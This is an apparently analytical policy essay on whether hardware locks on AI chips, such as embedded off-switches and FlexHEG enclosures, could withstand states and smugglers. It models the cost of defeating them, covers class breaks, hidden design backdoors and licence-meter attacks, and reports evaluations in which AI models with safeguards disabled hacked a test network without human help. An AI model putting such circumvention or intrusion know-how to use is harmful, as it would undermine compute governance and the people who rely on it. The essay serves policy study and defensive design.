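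Cost would not stop a state from breaking the mechanism. If a programme employed 3,000 specialists at $200,000 each per year, it would cost $600 million a year. For a state with a million AI chips worth $30,000 each, that is 2% of the $30 billion of hardware it would be trying to unlock.

At that scale, a state might even be able to afford to attack chips one at a time. If one specialist needs a week per chip, 3,000 specialists could unlock about 150,000 chips a year for about $4,000 each in labour. The work would be far slower and more expensive if each chip took months, if most chips didn't survive, or if there were too few circuit-editing machines, and Petrie and Aarne list the same factors. They think states can probably compromise the best enclosures available today, but find it hard to estimate what each one would cost to defeat.

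Physical attacks on chips are getting easier in some ways and harder in others. O'Gara and colleagues report that electron microscopes and focused ion beams are getting cheaper, and that the methods chipmakers use to find faults also help attackers. But the smallest features on advanced chips are now too fine for the most common ion-beam tools to edit, according to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*.

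### Whether one success spreads

For physical attacks, Petrie's embedded off-switch would reverse the security engineers' saying that a defender has to win every time and an attacker only once. The attacker would have to disable thousands of security blocks on the chip without damaging the working circuits right beside them. Suppose a chip has 5,000 blocks, an engineer can safely disable any one of them 99.9% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the chip. Only about 0.7% of chips would survive the attack. A team that succeeded once would have to repeat nearly all the work on the next chip.

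Petrie's blocks do much less against a stolen signing key. Every block accepts licences that carry the authoriser's signature, so whoever steals the private key can license every chip that trusts it. The design fixes the matching public key permanently in the silicon, so an attacker cannot replace it, but the maker cannot replace it after a theft either. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together and giving different batches of chips different keys. He also wants some blocks to use other kinds of cryptography, or none, in case a state secretly knows a weakness in one method.

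Petrie and Aarne describe a similar problem with enclosures that destroy a secret key when someone opens them. If the chip needs that key to decrypt its firmware, a tampered chip should be useless. But an attacker who obtains one working copy of the firmware can use it on every chip, and a single rogue employee at the manufacturer could leak it.

Step 3 is therefore well founded where chips share a secret or a piece of code, and much weaker where the attacker has to work on the physical circuits. Some attackers don't need a success to spread to other chips. Petrie and Aarne note that compromising one device might be enough to steal sensitive data, whereas getting round licences might mean modifying thousands or millions of devices.

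### Whether a break can stay secret

A state that openly leaves the agreement at least warns other governments that the attack has begun. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers the more worrying case of a state that stays in while it looks for a flaw. All the member states' chips enforce the same rules, and they accept new rules or firmware only if enough members have signed them. One state secretly discovers a vulnerability that would let it quickly compromise a very large number of chips. If it can also block updates by withholding its signature, the others can't change the rules in response. It becomes the only state that the rules don't bind, and its rivals might take drastic action to stop it from gaining too much power.

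The signatures exist so that no member can rewrite the rules alone, but in this scenario they protect the cheater. Petrie and Aarne allow different kinds of update to require approval from different parties, so a treaty could let a smaller group approve security repairs. Members would then have to trust that group not to pass off a new restriction as a repair.

A state might be able to plant a flaw instead of having to find one. Petrie and Aarne point out that the states bound by a treaty may help to design the chips, and could steer the design towards a hidden weakness, such as an enclosure vulnerable to one particular kind of laser attack. The third FlexHEG volume argues that randomly sampling and imaging finished chips would make tampering at the factory extremely difficult. But sampling compares chips with their design, so it won't reveal a weakness in the design itself. Outside experts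 would have to spot it by reading the plans, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that growing complexity makes hidden sabotage harder to find.

States have kept breaks like this secret before. British codebreakers read German Enigma messages for much of the Second World War while Germany went on trusting the machine. But a flaw in a chip loses value while a state waits to use it, because another government may find and repair it or new chips may replace the old ones. The state also has to test its method on real hardware, and the third FlexHEG volume suggests having chips log every period without power, so that owners would have to explain the gaps to inspectors. A state could plausibly hold a break in reserve for a few months, but relying on it for years would be risky.

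### From "a state can break it" to "don't deploy it"

Even if the first five steps are right, step 6 does not follow from them. If the mechanism suddenly fails, a government loses only what it gave up because it trusted the mechanism. The conclusion also leaves out every user who isn't a state. The third FlexHEG volume notes that a mechanism can help one country enforce its own export controls without being trustworthy to all countries.

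The best reply to step 6 is that nobody can meet the sceptics' standard without deploying something first. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recounts that David Dalrymple, who originated the FlexHEG idea, imagined chips that had no software bugs and could not be tampered with. He and his co-authors came to think this was probably infeasible for early versions, partly because nobody could justify so much trust in a technology "before it has seen widespread real-world deployment". A government that refuses to deploy any mechanism until it is near perfect may therefore never get the evidence it needs to judge whether one is.

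This reply is good but incomplete, because the possibility of a secret break limits what we can learn from deployment. Smugglers and hobbyists reveal flaws by using or publishing them. A state that finds a flaw in an early version has strong reason to say nothing and hope that later versions keep it. Ten years without a known break would therefore be good evidence that a chip resists smugglers but weak evidence that it resists a military rival. The third FlexHEG volume proposes paying intelligence agencies to attack the production process and report what they find. That would help, but an agency might keep a very valuable flaw secret.

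The case still holds as a warning about what governments give up in return for a mechanism. The memo's promise to replace registries and inspections is the clearest example of a bad trade, because those would reveal a failure of the mechanism. Relaxing export controls is another. O'Gara and colleagues expect that governments might need extremely high confidence before doing so, and would probably still want several layers of defence.

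The warning applies most strongly to a treaty between military rivals that limits their most powerful AI systems. Under such a treaty, a state that trusts the chips may fall behind permanently, and even an unbroken chip could fail if one side merely suspects that the other can bypass it. Ansari finds that the mechanisms such a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering and built-in enforcement, are also the least mature. With today's technology, the sceptics are right that a government should not rely on such chips alone for its security. The same weakness matters far less for a thousand chips sold to a foreign cloud company, because a break would at worst mean losing control of those chips.

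## How the strength needed depends on who is bound and what is promised

A chip whose protections a state laboratory could break in six months might be useless for enforcing a treaty but more than adequate for catching a dishonest reseller. Lennart Heim, who studies how computing power can be used in AI policy, therefore recommends first identifying the threat, then deciding what assurance would address it, and only then choosing the mechanism.

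Suppose American officials fear that a cloud company in Malaysia will quietly resell its chips to a buyer in China. They need to find out within a few weeks, while they can still refuse the company its next shipment. Timed location checks could reveal the resale, and the chip's key only has to be too hard for a reseller to extract. If the officials instead fear that the Chinese government will train a much more powerful system than it has agreed to, even the strongest location checks give no assurance, because the forbidden training can happen in the data center where the chips are supposed to be.

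### Three kinds of adversary

In the mildest of the three settings CNAS distinguishes, the minimally adversarial one, the owner might cheat if it were easy but won't put much effort into it. A large cloud company required to report its customers' biggest training runs could fit this description, and signed firmware and reports may be enough for it. Petrie and Aarne think that even software backed by the security features of today's processors may be enough for domestic regulation, since a company could hardly hide a major effort to attack the software.

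A covertly adversarial owner will spend a lot on an attack but has something to lose if caught. Tamper evidence suits this case if inspectors can visit occasionally. An openly adversarial owner, such as a military laboratory with smuggled chips, has no reason to care about broken seals, so all the protection has to be in the chip. CNAS's long-term goal of full tamper-proofing is relevant to this second case. CNAS wants the Commerce Department to decide which security features to require by studying the likely attackers in each export setting, with help from the intelligence agencies.

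The sorting is useful, but the same party can fall into different categories. Petrie and Aarne treat domestic AI developers as covert adversaries, who might tamper with a few chips and then report them as lost. A chip that needed only a seal can also end up in openly hostile hands if a well-behaved cloud company goes bankrupt or the local government seizes its data center. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that export rules could require tamper response as a precaution against such seizures. So a regulator has to consider who might hold the chip over its working life, as well as who is buying it.

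### Promises about the past and promises about the future

In Petrie and Aarne's account, the protection a chip needs depends on what its owner has promised. Tamper evidence is enough if the owner has promised to report truthfully what its chips have done. They argue that if the owner has promised that its chips will not do something in future, the chip also needs a tamper response that permanently disables it, because the owner may decide to break the promise openly.

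A treaty between two countries illustrates the difference. In September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI, Axios reported. Suppose, for illustration, that it led to an agreement covering 100,000 chips in each country.

In one version, each government reports every training run above a certain size once a quarter. The chips count their work and sign the totals, and each side's inspectors check the other's enclosures at random. To hide a large run, a government would have to alter the counters or steal the keys of thousands of chips without leaving marks, and random checks would probably catch tampering on that scale. The seals don't need to prevent a government from leaving the agreement, since it can simply stop reporting, and its partner will notice the missing report and can stop complying too. Petrie and Aarne treat states under a verification treaty as covert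 adversaries only, because open refusal would make the verification system pointless.

In the other version, both governments promise not to train anything above the size limit for two years, and their chips block larger runs unless both have signed a permission. Fourteen months in, one government announces it is leaving. Its engineers cut open the enclosures, disable the limit and start training. Every seal has worked, since any inspector can see the damage, but the partner was counting on ten more months, and its own chips still block large runs. With a tamper response that ruins the chip when its enclosure is opened, the departing government would lose 100,000 chips, worth $3 billion at $30,000 each, and would have to find replacements before it could train anything.

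The two promises also differ in what the tamper response has to destroy. Erasing the chip's secret keys is enough to protect a reporting agreement, because the chip can no longer sign a false report. It is not enough to protect a training limit if the chip still computes at full speed without its keys, because a government that leaves the agreement could keep training on it. The FlexHEG design therefore has an optional response that blows microscopic fuses and leaves the chip unable to compute.

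Expiring licences seem to get round this problem, because a monthly licence turns a two-year promise into 24 one-month promises. Petrie and Aarne describe a version that might need no new hardware, in which owners get their next licence only after giving auditors evidence that they have followed the rules. Expiring licences work against an owner caught cheating whose chips still obey the licence. A government that has openly left the agreement will attack the licence meter instead, so the meter needs the same protection as the training limit.

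No tamper response can make a promise permanent. A state that can manufacture AI chips could leave an agreement gradually by making new ones without the mechanism, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* acknowledges. This limits how much strength is useful. If a state could replace its restricted chips within four years, an enclosure that resists attack for ten years is little better than one that resists for four. A state with plenty of unrestricted chips could leave at once, so enforcement on only some of its chips adds little to a reporting agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* also concludes that an actor willing to break the rules openly would move its work to other hardware.

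### Treaty partners and unwilling buyers

Hardware governance can be weaker in some respects when it enforces a treaty than when it targets smuggling, but it must be stronger in others, because a treaty partner has agreed to the rules and a buyer of smuggled chips has not.

Treaty partners can let each other into their facilities. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system that rivals could fit to existing AI hardware, in principle with off-the-shelf parts. Guards, access controls and inspections would ensure that the monitoring devices are the right ones and correctly wired. Nobody would have to examine the silicon in depth, and confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. Tamper-evident seals and signing keys would add protection, but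 the system would never rely on them alone. Most of the protection would come from the building and the people in it, so the chip's own security can be quite weak.

Nobody can inspect a smuggled chip, and Petrie (2025) points out that it can't be reliably switched off remotely either, because the owner can keep it in an unknown location and shield it from outside signals. His off-switch therefore relies on permission that expires, like an operating licence. Hiding the chip doesn't stop the permission from expiring, but the mechanism has to withstand an owner who can work on it undisturbed.

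*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that verification between treaty partners doesn't have to make every violation impossible, because states in an agreement want any cheating to stay secret. It borrows a condition from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, that a covert adversary won't cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught is greater than the expected gain. If cheating is worth $10 billion to a state and being caught would cost it $50 billion, any chance of detection above 20% is enough to deter it. A covert cheater also risks exposure with every failed attack on a chip, while an openly hostile owner can keep trying.

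The argument is sound for modest violations and weaker for the largest ones. The condition treats the gain from cheating and the cost of being caught as separate quantities, but a lead in AI could affect both. If the cheat is already far ahead when its partner finds out, the partner may be too weak to punish it. If that cut the cost of being caught from $50 billion to $5 billion, even certain detection would not deter a state that expects to gain $10 billion. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, which considers whether the protected areas of today's processors could monitor compliance with a treaty, MIRI likewise expects the parties to have strong incentives to cheat covertly.

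Partners can also exploit the trust a treaty gives them. A government might move some of its registered chips to a secret data center and report them as lost. If chips regularly go missing for innocent reasons, the other side can't prove the report is false. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests rebuilding confidence by verifiably denying operating licences to the missing chips. Even a reporting agreement may therefore need a few chips with protection that works against unwilling buyers.

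A treaty can require stronger hardware controls than preventing smuggling does, mainly because of who is bound. The states most worth binding are the leading AI powers, which have the best laboratories and the most to gain from breaking the controls. Smugglers have fewer resources, and an exporting government can tolerate losing some chips to them.

Treaty chips also need protection from their makers. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a means of sabotage in the design of chips that other countries will use. A signal or timer might shut the chips down, or they might make small, unpredictable errors that hold up AI development. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges. A state that suspects such a backdoor can refuse to sign the treaty, whereas an exporting country can enforce its own controls without the buyer's trust. Even so, *International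 Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that showing buyers what the mechanism does would help trade.

### Designs that rivals could both trust

MIRI considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem with monitoring through processors' protected areas. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines several ways for rivals to trust the same chip.

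The quickest way is to adapt security components already on the market. An international body could adopt them as an interim standard. But chipmakers design these components in a hurry and for lower stakes, and often tie them closely to their own proprietary circuits. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip design, avoid many of these problems because anyone can study the plans.

Reading the plans may not reveal a weakness that somebody put there on purpose. The FlexHEG researchers mention long-standing suspicions that America's National Security Agency (NSA) weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Critics distrusted tables inside DES, a 1970s standard, because its designers would not explain how they had chosen the numbers. The numbers turned out to make DES stronger against an attack that academics published only around 1990, so an explanation could have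 settled the suspicion years earlier.

If experts from each side designed a chip together, they would justify every choice to one another, so a choice with no good reason behind it would stand out. This matters most for the enclosure, because engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a program or circuit meets its specification, but they have no comparable method for showing that an enclosure is hard to break into.

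Rival blocs that can't work together could each build their own version of the guarantee processor, the small chip that checks what the AI chip is doing. Both processors would go into every device, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the other had it too. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device if they didn't expect the blocs to collude. Both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, so each might build its own, with one enclosure inside the other. The FlexHEG researchers suggest, as an illustration, that duplication might raise the overhead from 5% of the chip's cost to 10%, or from $1,500 to $3,000 on a $30,000 chip.

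Duplication doesn't protect against an honest mistake in the shared specification, because both processors would contain it. It also gives saboteurs another target, since making either processor disagree with the other can stop the device. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and letting any two outvote the third, but worry that adding manufacturers increases the risk of sabotage.

Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips. Each would then want to make its enclosures as hard to open as possible, and could not exploit a hidden weakness without access to its rival's data centers. Exchanging guarantee processors in the same way would be dangerous, because the maker could leave a flaw that let it restrict the rival's chips.

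All of these methods take time and cooperation that a government doesn't need to enforce its own export rules. The methods may also be unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concedes that simpler verification could make the whole FlexHEG design redundant if the main states trusted each other enough.

### How strong is strong enough

The FlexHEG researchers' model of when states would keep an agreement can also be used to set the required strength. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives the model's general form. Keeping the agreement is again worth 1 to each of two rival powers, and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0. If one power breaks the agreement, the other abandons it as soon as it notices, and the race that follows ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If there is no catastrophe, the power that broke the agreement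 first wins with probability *q*, and winning is worth *W*.

Breaking the agreement is therefore worth *W* × (1 − *p*) × *q*. Neither side gains by breaking it as long as this is less than 1, which means that *q* must stay below 1 / (*W* × (1 − *p*)). The limit on *q* changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe in a race (*p*) | Highest chance of winning at which the agreement holds (*q*) |
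|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

In the model, the strength of the chip affects *q*. Between equal rivals, *q* is close to 50% if each would notice a violation at once, and it rises with the length of the cheater's secret head start. With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10%, the chips and inspections have to keep cheating from raising a state's chances from about 50% to 74%, but they don't have to make cheating impossible. A chip that a state could break might meet that standard if inspectors noticed quickly, and even an unbreakable chip might not if the state had enough unrestricted chips hidden elsewhere.

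The FlexHEG researchers chose 1.5 for *W* as a compromise. A state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put *W* between 2 and 10, while one that mostly wanted to keep what it has would put it near 1. For *p*, they cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raise this to 10% because the survey didn't ask about a world without coordination, and because a race might also cause smaller catastrophes such as a great-power war.

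If the risk of catastrophe is high enough, breaking the agreement is never worthwhile, however large the head start. Under the model's condition, this happens when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third when *W* is 1.5. The published text gives the threshold as 1/*W*, or two thirds, an algebraic error that doesn't affect the 74% figure.

The same condition also shows when a leading power would join an agreement. If it has an 80% chance of winning and *W* is 1.5, it gains by joining only if it puts the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. If concessions from its rival raised the agreement's value to the leader from 1 to 1.1, a risk above about 8% would be enough.

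*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* concludes that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on built-in limits. When one side breaks a verification agreement, the other can respond immediately because nothing restricts its chips. Under built-in limits, a secret violation leaves the rival's chips still restricted, so *q* is higher. If the chips locked whenever their firmware approval expired, the cheater might even be able to shut down its rival's chips by refusing to sign the next approval. The paper's remedy is to let some of the other signatories extend the old approval.

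Built-in limits would be better if a few hours of unrestricted computing could bring a decisive advantage, because the other side would have no time to respond. In April 2025 the researchers didn't find such a rapid advantage particularly plausible. Under reporting agreements, both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race if the agreement collapsed. In the model, though, the prospect of a more dangerous race makes each side less willing to start one.

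These results depend on generous simplifications. The model treats conquest by a rival as no better than a nuclear war or a takeover by AI, although most governments would surely prefer conquest. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the highest tolerable *q* would fall from 74% to about 68%. The model also assumes that the winner can't reduce the risk of catastrophe, though a state with a big lead might slow down and take more care. And it treats any detected violation as the end of the agreement, whereas real governments would have to decide how to interpret a refused inspection or a handful of missing chips.

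The two governments also have to believe the model's estimates. A leader who wrongly thinks that secretly breaking the agreement would give a 90% chance of winning has as much reason to cheat as one who is right, and might do so even if better-informed advisers considered the agreement safe.

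## Whether defeating one chip defeats them all

How much a state gains by secretly breaking a mechanism depends partly on how many chips it can unlock. A class break, in which one exploit works on every chip of the same design, could unlock the state's whole stock within days, while an attack that must be repeated on each chip in a laboratory may never reach enough chips to affect an AI race. Supporters of early deployment tend to have the chip-by-chip attack in mind, while sceptics tend to be thinking of a class break.

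### When evasion pays

One rule covers both cases. An owner who cares only about money will unlock chips when

*V* > *F*/*N* + *c* + *P*

Here *V* is what an unlocked chip is worth to the owner, *F* is the one-time cost of finding a working attack, and *N* is the number of chips the owner can use it on. The work on each chip costs *c*, including machine time and the price of any chips ruined. *P* is the expected penalty per chip, which is the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss, divided by *N*. A large owner can spread *F* over many chips but pays *c* for each one.

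Ansari, Petrie and Aarne disagree about *c* but give no figures for it, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose two attacks each cost $30 million to develop, and nobody faces a penalty. One exploits a flaw that all the chips share and costs another $100 per chip. The other requires $20,000 of laboratory work on each chip.

| Attack | One-time cost (*F*) | Work per chip (*c*) | Total per chip for 1,000 chips | Total per chip for 100,000 chips |
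|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw | $30 million | $100 | $30,100 | $400 |
| Laboratory attack | $30 million | $20,000 | $50,000 | $20,300 |

If an unlocked chip is worth $15,000, neither attack is profitable for an owner with 1,000 chips. With 100,000 chips, exploiting the shared flaw earns about $1.46 billion after costs, while the laboratory attack still loses $5,300 per chip. The laboratory attack would lose money with any number of chips, because the work on each one costs more than the chip is worth. But a state that can't buy advanced chips openly might value each one at $60,000, and the laboratory attack would then be profitable above 750 chips.

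A high fixed cost of attack (*F*) protects only against small owners. A per-chip cost (*c*) greater than the value of unlocking a chip (*V*) protects against owners of any size. Rohlf wants the cost of an attack to rise with each device, but the size of the increase also matters. An attack that took $1,000 of work per chip would meet his condition and still be very profitable.

Designers can also reduce *N* by giving each batch of chips its own authorisation key, as *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends. If 100,000 chips came in ten batches, and each batch needed its own $30 million attack, breaking them all would cost $3,000 per chip, which is still well worth paying if each broken chip is worth $15,000. With a hundred batches, the cost would rise to $30,000 per chip and exceed that value. This assumes that stealing the tenth key is as hard as stealing the first, which won't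 be true if the authoriser keeps all the keys in the same vault.

### Whether laboratory attacks scale

Ansari thinks that attacks on one chip at a time don't scale even for a state, while Petrie and Aarne think a state could make them routine. Under the rule, which view is right depends on how much work each chip takes. At $200,000 a year for a specialist, $60,000 pays for about three and a half months of labour. If unlocking a chip takes longer than that, Ansari is right even about a state that values each chip at $60,000. If it takes two weeks, the labour costs about $8,000 per chip, and such a state would find it worth spending $800 million to unlock 100,000 chips. A government could find out which view is closer to the truth by having a laboratory try to unlock a few dozen chips.

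Equipment may limit a state before money does. If each chip took a week on a circuit-editing machine, a laboratory with ten machines would finish about 500 chips a year, and a state that wanted 100,000 within a year would need about 2,000 machines. Chipmakers use the same kind of machine to find faults, and its manufacturers would probably notice an order that large.

Ruined chips hurt smugglers more than states. If an attack ruins half the chips, a smuggler who pays $30,000 for each one spends an extra $30,000 for every chip that survives, which would probably end the business. A state whose treaty chips have just locked has no other use for them, so it loses little more than the labour spent on each ruined chip. Half its chips end up working, when otherwise none would.

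The size of the enclosure also changes *c*. Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures around a single chip, a server tray or a whole rack, and expect the larger ones to be quicker to design and install because they needn't fit tightly around a particular chip. But an attacker who opens one gets access to every chip inside. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so spending $40,000 to open a rack-sized enclosure would come to about $560 per GPU. A chip-level barrier would probably force the attacker to use advanced tools on every chip. The enclosures that governments could install soonest may therefore be the cheapest per chip to defeat.

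### Thousands of checks on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch tries to make *c* as large as possible. Each of its thousands of security blocks works independently, in the same way:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it out, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever authorises the chip's use.
3. The authoriser signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
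4. The block checks the signature against a public key in its own circuits and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation uses up one unit of the allowance, and at zero the block stops the piece of logic it controls.

That logic can be very simple, such as a switch that sends data left or right depending on its address, as long as the chip can't work without it. An owner can't reuse an old licence, because the block requires a signature on a new random 128-bit number each time, and a repeat is practically impossible.

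Suppose, again for illustration, that a chip has 5,000 blocks and that a circuit-editing machine can disable one in ten minutes. Disabling them all would take about 35 days of continuous work, compared with ten minutes for a chip with a single check. Unlocking 10,000 chips in a year would take about 950 machines running nonstop. The blocks would also make their checks at random moments, so an attacker couldn't disrupt them all with one well-timed disturbance to the power supply.

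The protection depends on the attacker having to defeat the blocks one at a time. An error in the block's design would appear in every block of every chip, so exploiting it might be a class break. A way of making all the random number generators repeat themselves might also be one, since a single recorded licence would then work indefinitely. Petrie proposes mixing several kinds of block on each chip, some of which would replace the random number with a permanent count of the licences used.

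One design would use no cryptography. The chip would share 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each monthly licence would have to supply 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years, an owner who had recorded every licence would know about half the bits. To forge the next licence, the owner would have to guess the other 25, which would take about a year at one guess per second. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* only sketches this design, however.

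An attacker also doesn't have to restore the whole chip. The paper considers attackers who rearrange their computations to use only the parts of the chip that no block controls, and it recommends auditing the layout so that several blocks guard every path. It is harder to stop an attacker from using a partly damaged chip. Chipmakers already sell GPUs with faulty cores switched off, so an attacker who ruined some cores might still be able to use the rest. More chips would then survive the attack than if a single mistake ruined the whole chip.

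Ansari's doubt that such small blocks have room for good defences is partly misplaced. In the main design, measuring a block's power use would reveal no secret key, because checking a signature takes only the public key. The doubt does apply to the alternative blocks that store secret keys, and to glitching attacks on any of the blocks. But space is probably not the obstacle, because even if better defences tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 1.5% of the H100's transistors.

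The paper mainly aims to stop a secret, non-government project with a budget of perhaps $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. To do that, the whole attack must cost more than $100,000 per chip, a threshold that a hired team could test. The paper's "ambitious" threat model is a state that attacks its chips openly.

No such test has taken place, because the off-switch exists only as a design. Its transistor counts come from circuits that other researchers published. Nobody has shown that a chipmaker could fit thousands of blocks among the working circuits without slowing the chip, or measured how often an attempt to cut out a block succeeds. The paper acknowledges that the blocks could complicate the physical design, and that a flaw in them could stop legitimate owners from using their chips.

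### A quicker lock in firmware

The firmware version of the licence could be deployed sooner but gives up most of this protection. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, roughly estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. A chipmaker could then install it within a year, including on chips it had already sold, while a hardware version would take two to four years. Both would use the same licences, so the regulator could set up its procedures with the firmware version and keep them when the hardware version arrived.

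The licensing design's main weakness is that every chip runs the same code. Besides secure boot, the design relies on a counter in permanent memory that can only increase, which the chip uses to reject firmware older than a set minimum. If the maker signs a flawed release, it can fix the flaw in the next one, but each chip's counter rises only when the owner installs the update. Petrie notes that the owner of a chip last updated before the flawed release could install that release and exploit the flaw indefinitely. A regulator can refuse licences to chips that haven't been updated, but this won't deter an owner who has used the flaw to run chips without them.

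Physical attacks might scale better here too, since the attacker has to get past one check at start-up rather than thousands. Petrie accepts that the firmware design is open to such attacks. He hopes they would need expensive equipment and be unreliable across thousands of chips, but he has no measurements to support this.

The permanent memory may also be too small. Each licence could use up one bit, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 60 spare bits, a chip could receive one licence a month for five years. With 20, each licence would have to last three months to cover the same period, and a regulator that discovered a diverted chip might have to wait up to three months for it to stop.

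Petrie inferred from NVIDIA's public documents that the H100 has the necessary security features, but the documents don't show how much of this memory is free. He reported no prototype, so the firmware lock, like the embedded one, is untested on a real chip. It could be tested much sooner, though, because the chips it needs are already on the market.

### How comparable protections have fared

The closest commercial precedent is NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining. In February 2021, the company began to slow mining on some of its graphics cards so that more of them would go to gamers. The first version failed when NVIDIA accidentally released a driver without the limit, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. NVIDIA introduced a revised limit that May, but by August the mining company NiceHash had software that restored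 70% of the cards' mining speed.

The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that NiceHash announced a full unlock for most of the cards in May 2022. The revised limit had lasted three months before a partial break and a year before a full one. Two newer cards had a stronger version of the limit, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* reported that NiceHash soon restored 90% of their speed.

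This was a pure class break. NiceHash paid to develop the method, and its customers only had to install a program. A smuggler with fifty chips could similarly benefit if somebody else found a flaw and sold it. *N* should therefore include all the chips that a method's developer can reach through customers, as well as the developer's own.

The mining limit had to recognise a particular kind of work and slow only that, whereas a licence stops everything, so Petrie expects a licence to be simpler to design. But the people trying to defeat an AI chip's licence could include states, which have far more to spend than a mining company.

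Phone security has had mixed success at keeping governments out. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside company to open a single iPhone 5c, an older model without Apple's Secure Enclave. Senator Dianne Feinstein later put the price at $900,000, and the FBI's director said the method didn't work on newer models. By 2018 an American company, Grayshift, was selling police forces a device that could unlock 300 iPhones for $15,000, or $50 each. Apple's updates have since blocked many such methods. A Cellebrite document leaked in 2024 showed that the company, which also sells unlocking tools to police, could not yet open iPhones running the latest software.

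The price fell from $900,000 to $50 largely because of *N*. Grayshift could spread its research over thousands of phones, while the FBI's supplier had only one to open. Phones recover from such breaks because their owners want the updates. Rohlf expects repairs to be harder on AI chips, which would be in the adversary's hands.

Security features in servers have done worse. Ansari calls the history of SGX, a protected area inside Intel's processors, cautionary because researchers have found one vulnerability after another in it. In 2025, academic teams with physical access defeated the security features of Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost between about $50 and $1,000. That price is not *F*, because it leaves out the researchers' months of work, and it is not *c*, because an attacker could use the same equipment on one server after another.

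Attackers much poorer than a state broke most of these protections within a few years, which supports the sceptics' view of shared code. This record is a poor guide to designs like the embedded off-switch, because none of these products required an attacker to alter thousands of circuits on every device.

### What AI does to the cost of finding a flaw

Finding a flaw is largely a search through code, and AI models have become much better at it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network had been through a security review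 and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The first two conditions weaken the test as a guide to attacks on companies, but they match an attack on a chip quite well, because a state can use a model that has no safeguards and nobody is watching when an owner experiments on its own hardware. The bigger difference is that a company network has many programs that can each go wrong, while the code that guards a chip's start-up is small and its maker can check it very thoroughly.

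Embedded software is a closer comparison. Geller (2026) reports in *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* that researchers at the security firm Forescout used an AI tool to find 99 vulnerabilities in ten widely used pieces of networking software for small devices. The search took 90 hours, and they estimated it would have taken nine months without the tool. Nine months is about 1,400 working hours, so the search was roughly sixteen times faster. Ansari also mentions automated tools, not necessarily AI models, that rediscovered flaws experts had first found by hand in the protected areas of small chips.

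AI models still fail against the hardest targets. The security company Irregular tests models with challenges on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any at the top level, "elite". The boot code of an AI chip may well belong at that level.

If AI cut *F* from $30 million to $3 million in the earlier example, exploiting the shared flaw would become profitable for an owner with about 200 chips instead of about 2,000. The laboratory attack would still lose money on chips worth $15,000 each, however many the owner had, because *c* alone is $20,000. For the state that values each chip at $60,000, the threshold for the laboratory attack would fall from 750 chips to 75, which hardly matters to a state that has thousands.

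AI should reduce *c* by less, because that cost comes mostly from handling physical objects. A model can help locate the security blocks, but that job needs doing only once per design, so it belongs to *F*. A person or machine still has to open each chip, align it under the ion beam and make the cuts, and a better model doesn't speed up the beam or restore a ruined chip. This is an inference from the kind of work involved, because the tests of AI models measure skill at software, not at physically modifying chips.

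Automation could still lower *c*, however. If half of the $20,000 were skilled labour and automation removed it, *c* would fall to $10,000. The laboratory attack would then be profitable for an owner with more than 6,000 chips worth $15,000 each. If a mechanism's safety depends on *c*, then *c* needs to be well above the value of the chip.

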